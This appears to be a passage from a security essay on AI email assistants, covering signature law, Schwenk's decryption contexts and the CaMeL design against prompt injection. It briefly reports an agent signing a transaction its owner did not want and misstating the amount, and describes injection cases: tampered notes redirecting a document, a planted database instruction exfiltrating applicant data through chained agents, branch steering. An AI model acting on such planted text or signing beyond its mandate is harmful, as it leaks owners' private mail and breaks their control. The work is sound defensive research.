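People who receive signed mail tend to assume that the key's owner approved it, but that assumption is less safe when an agent can sign. The agent Lobstar Wilde signed a transaction that did not reflect its owner's wishes or the amount the agent later said it had intended.

*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) requires that the signatory of an "advanced" electronic signature be able to use the signing key, "with a high level of confidence", under their sole control. The signature must also be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying them, and reveal any later change to the signed data. The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so an agent cannot be one. If an agent's signature counts as advanced, the signatory has to be the agent's owner.

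These provisions do not mention AI agents, and one can argue either way about whether the owner keeps sole control of the key. The owner chose the software, can disconnect it and may be the only person with access to the key. Ordinary mail programs also sign automatically, and people don't usually think this takes the key out of the owner's control. But the regulation refers to control over the key's *use*, not just its possession. If a stranger can cause a signature by sending a message, the owner can hardly have high confidence that they alone control that use. This second argument seems stronger for an agent that signs free text without asking than for one whose owner reads and approves each text before the tool signs it.

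Letters that the owner signed personally would also be open to doubt. If Bob and his agent use the same key, a recipient cannot tell which of them signed a letter, and Bob can blame the agent for any promise he regrets. That undermines the non-repudiation that signatures are supposed to provide.

Separate keys would avoid this. In Google's protocol, as You et al. describe it, the person approves a mandate on a trusted screen and the agent signs the payment with its own key. An email agent could have its own key too, with a certificate that identifies it as software acting for Bob. Recipients could then accept the agent's signature on a meeting time but require Bob's on a contract. A stranger might still get the agent to sign something, but could not present the result as Bob's own signature.

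## Tying the use of a key to sender and purpose: decryption contexts and CaMeL

Ambient authority is the fault in both a mail program that decrypts Alice's letter for anyone who re-sends it and an assistant that sends out private mail because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. Schwenk and his co-authors proposed in 2020 that a ciphertext should decrypt only inside the message its sender put it in. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, limits what an assistant can do with text according to where the text came from.

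### A ciphertext that opens only in its own message

When Bob forwards or replies to an encrypted email, his program decrypts it and encrypts the new message with a new session key. Schwenk and colleagues conclude that the original ciphertext never appears in a different message in normal use. If it does, an attacker has probably put it there.

They call the surroundings of a ciphertext its **decryption context**. This consists of the header lines that determine who sent the message and where replies go, together with the position of the encrypted part in the message's structure. Authenticated encryption already adds a checksum t that depends on the ciphertext C and the session key k. It can also cover "associated data", extra text that the program does not encrypt. If DC is the decryption context written out as a string, the checksum becomes

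t = MAC(k, C, DC)

The procedure has five steps.

1. Alice's program chooses a policy, which lists the headers to protect, and puts it in a new header.
2. It joins the values of those headers, a description of the message's structure and the policy itself into the string DC.
3. It encrypts the letter with DC as the associated data.
4. Bob's program reads the policy and builds the string again from the message as it arrived.
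5. It tries to decrypt the letter with that string. If the string differs from Alice's, the checksum does not match and the program returns an error instead of the text.

If an attacker mails the letter to Bob under their own name, the sender's address in the string changes and decryption fails. Adding a reply address that Alice did not use also changes the string, because her program recorded that header as empty. Hiding the letter inside a larger message changes the string too. The attacker cannot shorten the list of protected headers, because the policy is part of the string. They also cannot compute a new checksum without k. They can re-send the message with all of this intact, but then Bob's reply goes to Alice.

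The policy has to include every header that can redirect a reply. To find them, the researchers collected 8,091 header names from mailing-list archives and spam, put them all in one test email and checked where popular mail programs would send a reply. Some programs acted on obscure headers. KMail treated "Reply" as an abbreviation of "Reply-To", and two programs copied hidden "Bcc" addresses into a reply to all. Because the sender's program supplies the policy, it can add a newly discovered header without waiting for every recipient to update their software.

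This protection does not cover letters that Alice sent before her program supported it, which can still be decrypted in any context. It also covers only headers inside the message. The return address for bounces travels separately, so an encryption gateway would still need to redirect its bounces. Finally, the protection does not stop Bob from decrypting a signed letter from Alice and encrypting it again for Charlie, as Davis described.

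### Ten providers out of eleven

A check this strict could prevent people from decrypting their own mail, because mail servers often alter messages slightly in transit. Schwenk and colleagues therefore normalise the headers first, ignoring differences in spacing and the capitalisation of header names. They sent encrypted messages through eleven email providers, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud, and only Outlook.com changed the context enough to prevent decryption. It rewrote the address lines and rearranged the encrypted message, which already caused problems for ordinary OpenPGP mail.

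One failure in eleven understates the problem, since many people and companies use Microsoft's mail services. The test also did not cover mailing lists. Mailman adds a footer to each message, which would change the structure and make every protected message on such a list unreadable. The sender can choose a looser policy, and Schwenk and colleagues suggest that a whistleblower might accept some failed messages while a company might not. But a policy that ignored the structure would again let an attacker hide the letter inside another message.

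The researchers made small changes to the software, adding 28 lines to GnuPG and 204 to Enigmail and modifying 19 existing lines across the two programs. Mail without a policy decrypted as before.

### What the IETF recommended instead

In November 2020 Brinkmann, one of the researchers, told the IETF's OpenPGP mailing list that the draft standard would need to be amended to let mail programs supply their own associated data. He planned to propose the change once the working group resumed. Stephen Farrell, a participant, called it "interesting work". The IETF's 2025 guide for mail developers, *RFC 9787*, neither adopts the proposal nor cites the paper.

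Gillmor and colleagues instead require mail programs to protect the headers along with the body. When a message is encrypted, the sender's program puts a copy of the headers inside the encrypted part. Bob's program can then discover that a letter apparently from a stranger was originally from Alice, but only after decrypting it. Schwenk and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this approach because the program may already have processed the text in the attacker's message by then. A careful program could compare the headers before passing the text to anything else, but Alice would have to rely on Bob's software to do this.

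The guide is informational, not a binding standard, and Gillmor and colleagues acknowledge that most mail programs with encryption did not yet follow it. They call a proxy that decrypts mail for another program, as Proton Mail Bridge does, a "dangerous implementation choice". The mail program that receives the text may have no information about whether the message was encrypted or who signed it, and the proxy has none about what the mail program will do with the text. They have the same concern about any interface that handles messages without further context, which would include a simple decryption tool for an assistant.

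They think a proxy could be safe if it had a trustworthy way to report each message's protection. If it used an extra header for this, it would first have to remove any such header from incoming mail, because a stranger could have forged it.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the mail

CaMeL protects text after decryption. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to split an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads the mail. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads it instead. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's results by name, for example to display a summary, without seeing their contents.

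This prevents an instruction in an email from adding a step to the plan, but an attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. In an example from the CaMeL paper, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks for the address in the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there without any change to the plan.

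In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before any tool runs, a policy written in code checks the request and these records, then allows or refuses the request. In the example, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. If the owner does not already trust the address, the policy can refuse to send the document or ask the owner first.

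The records serve the same purpose as Hardy's capabilities, and the models cannot change them. A persuasive email may manipulate the quarantined model's output, but it cannot change the interpreter's record of where the email came from.

Using two models could also keep Alice's decrypted letter off an AI company's servers. The privileged model must be good at planning, but it sees only the owner's request. The quarantined model, which reads the letter, has an easier job, and Willison points out that a smaller model on the owner's computer might do it.

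### What CaMeL costs

The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the original test. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's task completion rate as 67%.

Later tests by developers of competing defences confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it interfered with ordinary tasks much more than earlier tests had shown. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and preserved 31.0% of legitimate activity. For three other agents, which handled shopping, daily errands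 and the code-hosting site GitHub, it preserved none, because the planner could not work out the whole task in advance.

Some of this difference may come from how the researchers set up their tests. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of what the tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add such descriptions in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* to get reasonable results. The planner's ability also matters. In their test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the assistant discovered during the task that it needed a step the plan did not include.

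Stronger models also make CaMeL look less necessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. One could argue that an owner with a recent model would lose completed tasks for no gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. I find this convincing for an assistant that can read encrypted mail, because a leak cannot be undone, but the lost tasks may matter more for an assistant that only sorts newsletters.

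### Gaps that later work found

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

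An email assistant could have this problem if it passed Alice's question to a separate agent that writes replies. To prevent it, the researchers send instructions and data through different channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. The share of maintenance tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

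Other researchers found errors in how the interpreter tracks information. Suppose a plan starts with "urgent" set to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the value stays "no", but it still depends on the email. The interpreter can miss this dependency and still label the value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a formally verified interpreter that tracks such dependencies, though its developers have tested their agent only on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time, so CaMeLoT adds rules about the whole sequence of actions. Such a rule could limit how many letters an assistant decrypts for one request.

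*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. This version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Each plan needed about 40 branches to cover what might appear on the screen, compared with about four in AgentDojo. An attacker could not add a branch but could influence which one the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this **branch steering**. They also say that designs like CaMeL have a fundamental difficulty with tasks in which untrusted data specifies what to do. A request to deal with one's email is often such a task.

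### "Answer today's questions from clients"

Suppose Bob asks his assistant for help with an encrypted message from Alice, a client, who wants to know what fee they agreed. The answer is in one of her earlier letters. Other messages in the inbox come from strangers or from an attacker who has taken over a client's account.

Nobody appears to have tested CaMeL on encrypted email, so the comparison below follows from the rules of the two designs. It assumes that every encrypted email has a decryption context with a strict policy. CaMeL's planner has Bob's list of clients and writes a plan: take each email from a listed address, have the quarantined model pick out the question, search Bob's mail for the answer, and send a reply to the listed address. A policy allows text from an email to go only to that email's sender and recipients.

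| What happens | Decryption contexts | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks about the fee in her own earlier letter | Allow both letters to decrypt | Sends Alice the answer |
| A stranger's message contains Alice's old ciphertext | Keep the letter encrypted | Skips the message |
| A client's hijacked account sends Alice's old ciphertext | Keep the letter encrypted | May send the letter back |
| A client's message tells the assistant to forward other mail | Have no effect | Has no such step in its plan |
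| A stranger claims to be a client | Have no effect | Skips the message if only Bob's list decides |
| The answer is in a letter from Carol, a supplier | Allow the letter to decrypt | Refuses, or asks Bob |
| Bob's software signs every reply | Have no effect | Signs unless a policy forbids it |

CaMeL can fail in the case of the hijacked account because it tracks where a text came from, and Alice's old letter arrives inside the client's message. If the decryption tool labels the decrypted letter as part of that message, the policy will let the assistant quote it back to the client. This is the covert content attack of 2019, with the assistant replying instead of Bob. Decryption contexts stop the attack because the letter fails to decrypt.

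The tool could label the text with Alice's name instead, but it would need good evidence that she wrote it. A matching decryption context shows that nobody has moved the ciphertext since it was encrypted, but not who encrypted it, so the tool would also need to check her signature.

The message telling the assistant to forward mail is the reverse case. The attacker wrote it for Bob, so its context is correct and it decrypts normally. CaMeL keeps the instruction away from the privileged model. The quarantined model may follow it when writing the answer, but that answer can go only to that client, and the policy blocks text from letters the client has not already seen. The client might still receive a false answer.

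How CaMeL treats a stranger who claims to be a client depends on the plan. If the plan has software compare the sender's address with Bob's list, the stranger's message cannot affect the result. If it instead asks the quarantined model whether a message "looks like it comes from a client", the stranger can influence the answer by branch steering. With a list, however, a genuine client who writes from a new address gets no reply.

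Any defence has to allow ordinary requests like Alice's question. CaMeL's default rule, as Tallam and Miller describe it, blocks any tool call whose inputs contain untrusted data. Under that rule the assistant could not answer anyone, because every answer draws on an incoming message. The looser policy assumed here lets the assistant tell Alice what was in her own letter. If the reply quotes that letter, the IETF guide's rule on replies requires Bob's program to encrypt the reply.

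The decision is harder when the answer is in Carol's letter. Bob may be happy to tell Alice the delivery date Carol gave him, but not the price Carol charges. No record of sources or readers can settle this, because it depends on what Bob wants to disclose. If Alice also asks to move a meeting, the assistant cannot do it, because the plan has no step for changing the calendar.

Decryption contexts do not affect signing. CaMeL could refuse to sign any text that came partly from incoming mail, but then it could not sign any reply in this example. The simplest solution is to send these replies encrypted but unsigned, or to sign them with the assistant's own key.

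### What a smartcard can see

A smartcard or USB token receives very little information about each use of the private key it holds. To decrypt a message, the mail program sends the card only the short encrypted session key from the front of the message. To sign one, it sends a digest. Neither reveals who sent the message, what it contains or who will receive the result. The card receives the same input whether Alice's ciphertext arrives in her own message or a stranger's, so it could not check a decryption context even if it had a screen.

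Some devices require the owner to touch a button or enter a code for each operation. Gillmor and colleagues note that this makes it awkward to decrypt many messages, and leave advice on such devices to a future document. Requiring a touch limits how often an attacker can use the key, so the slow attack on bounce messages, which needs thousands of decryptions, would be hopeless. But a covert content attack needs only one decryption, and Bob expects to touch the device when he opens his mail.

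A touch also shows only that someone was present. If an assistant asks the card to sign two digests while Bob expects one, he may think the first touch failed and press again.

A session key could provide a narrower permission because it opens only one message. Gillmor and colleagues mention that a mail program can store session keys to reread sent mail without the owner's private key. Similarly, Bob could use his card to open the letters relevant to a task and give the assistant only their session keys. Each key would work like one of Hardy's capabilities. An attacker who took over the assistant could read those letters but could not have any others decrypted. However, Bob would have to choose the letters himself, which is some of the work he wanted the assistant to do.

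### What an approval prompt has to show

Both designs leave some decisions to Bob, such as whether Alice may learn what Carol wrote. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, acknowledges that "user fatigue" is a problem. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

The best evidence here is the Anthropic study in which most testers approved a dangerous command, though it concerned programming, not email. Benchmarks that simulate the person can miss this problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its restrictions lowered task performance by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. A real owner might approve as many useful actions as the simulated human, but would probably approve more harmful ones.

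Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest reserving prompts for riskier actions. Under their scheme, an assistant could read a calendar without asking, but would need a quick confirmation to move a file and stronger approval to send an email. This would reduce prompts for many office tasks but not for answering clients, since every reply is an email and Bob would have to approve each one, even if he had twenty questions to answer.

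A better rule for this task would be to ask Bob only when text from a letter is about to reach someone who has not seen that letter. The assistant could then answer Alice's question about her own fee without asking him, and ask only about Carol's letter. Bob would see fewer prompts and might read each one.

The prompt also has to give Bob enough information to decide. The one in Straiker's attack on Antigravity did not, and neither would "Allow the assistant to send a reply?" A useful prompt would include Alice's address, the sentence from Carol's letter and a note that Alice has not seen it before. For decryption, it should name the sender of the message and, if there is a valid signature, the signer of the letter inside it. If those are different people, Bob has a reason to refuse.

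Before approving a signature, Bob needs to see the whole text and the recipient's address. The prompt should display the text without formatting, because the 2019 attacks used styling to hide one text and show another. Software outside the assistant has to produce the prompt from the exact data it will send to the key. If the assistant writes the prompt, an attacker who has misled the assistant can mislead Bob too. The software must also discard the approval if anything changes afterwards, so that Bob's consent to one email cannot authorise a different one.
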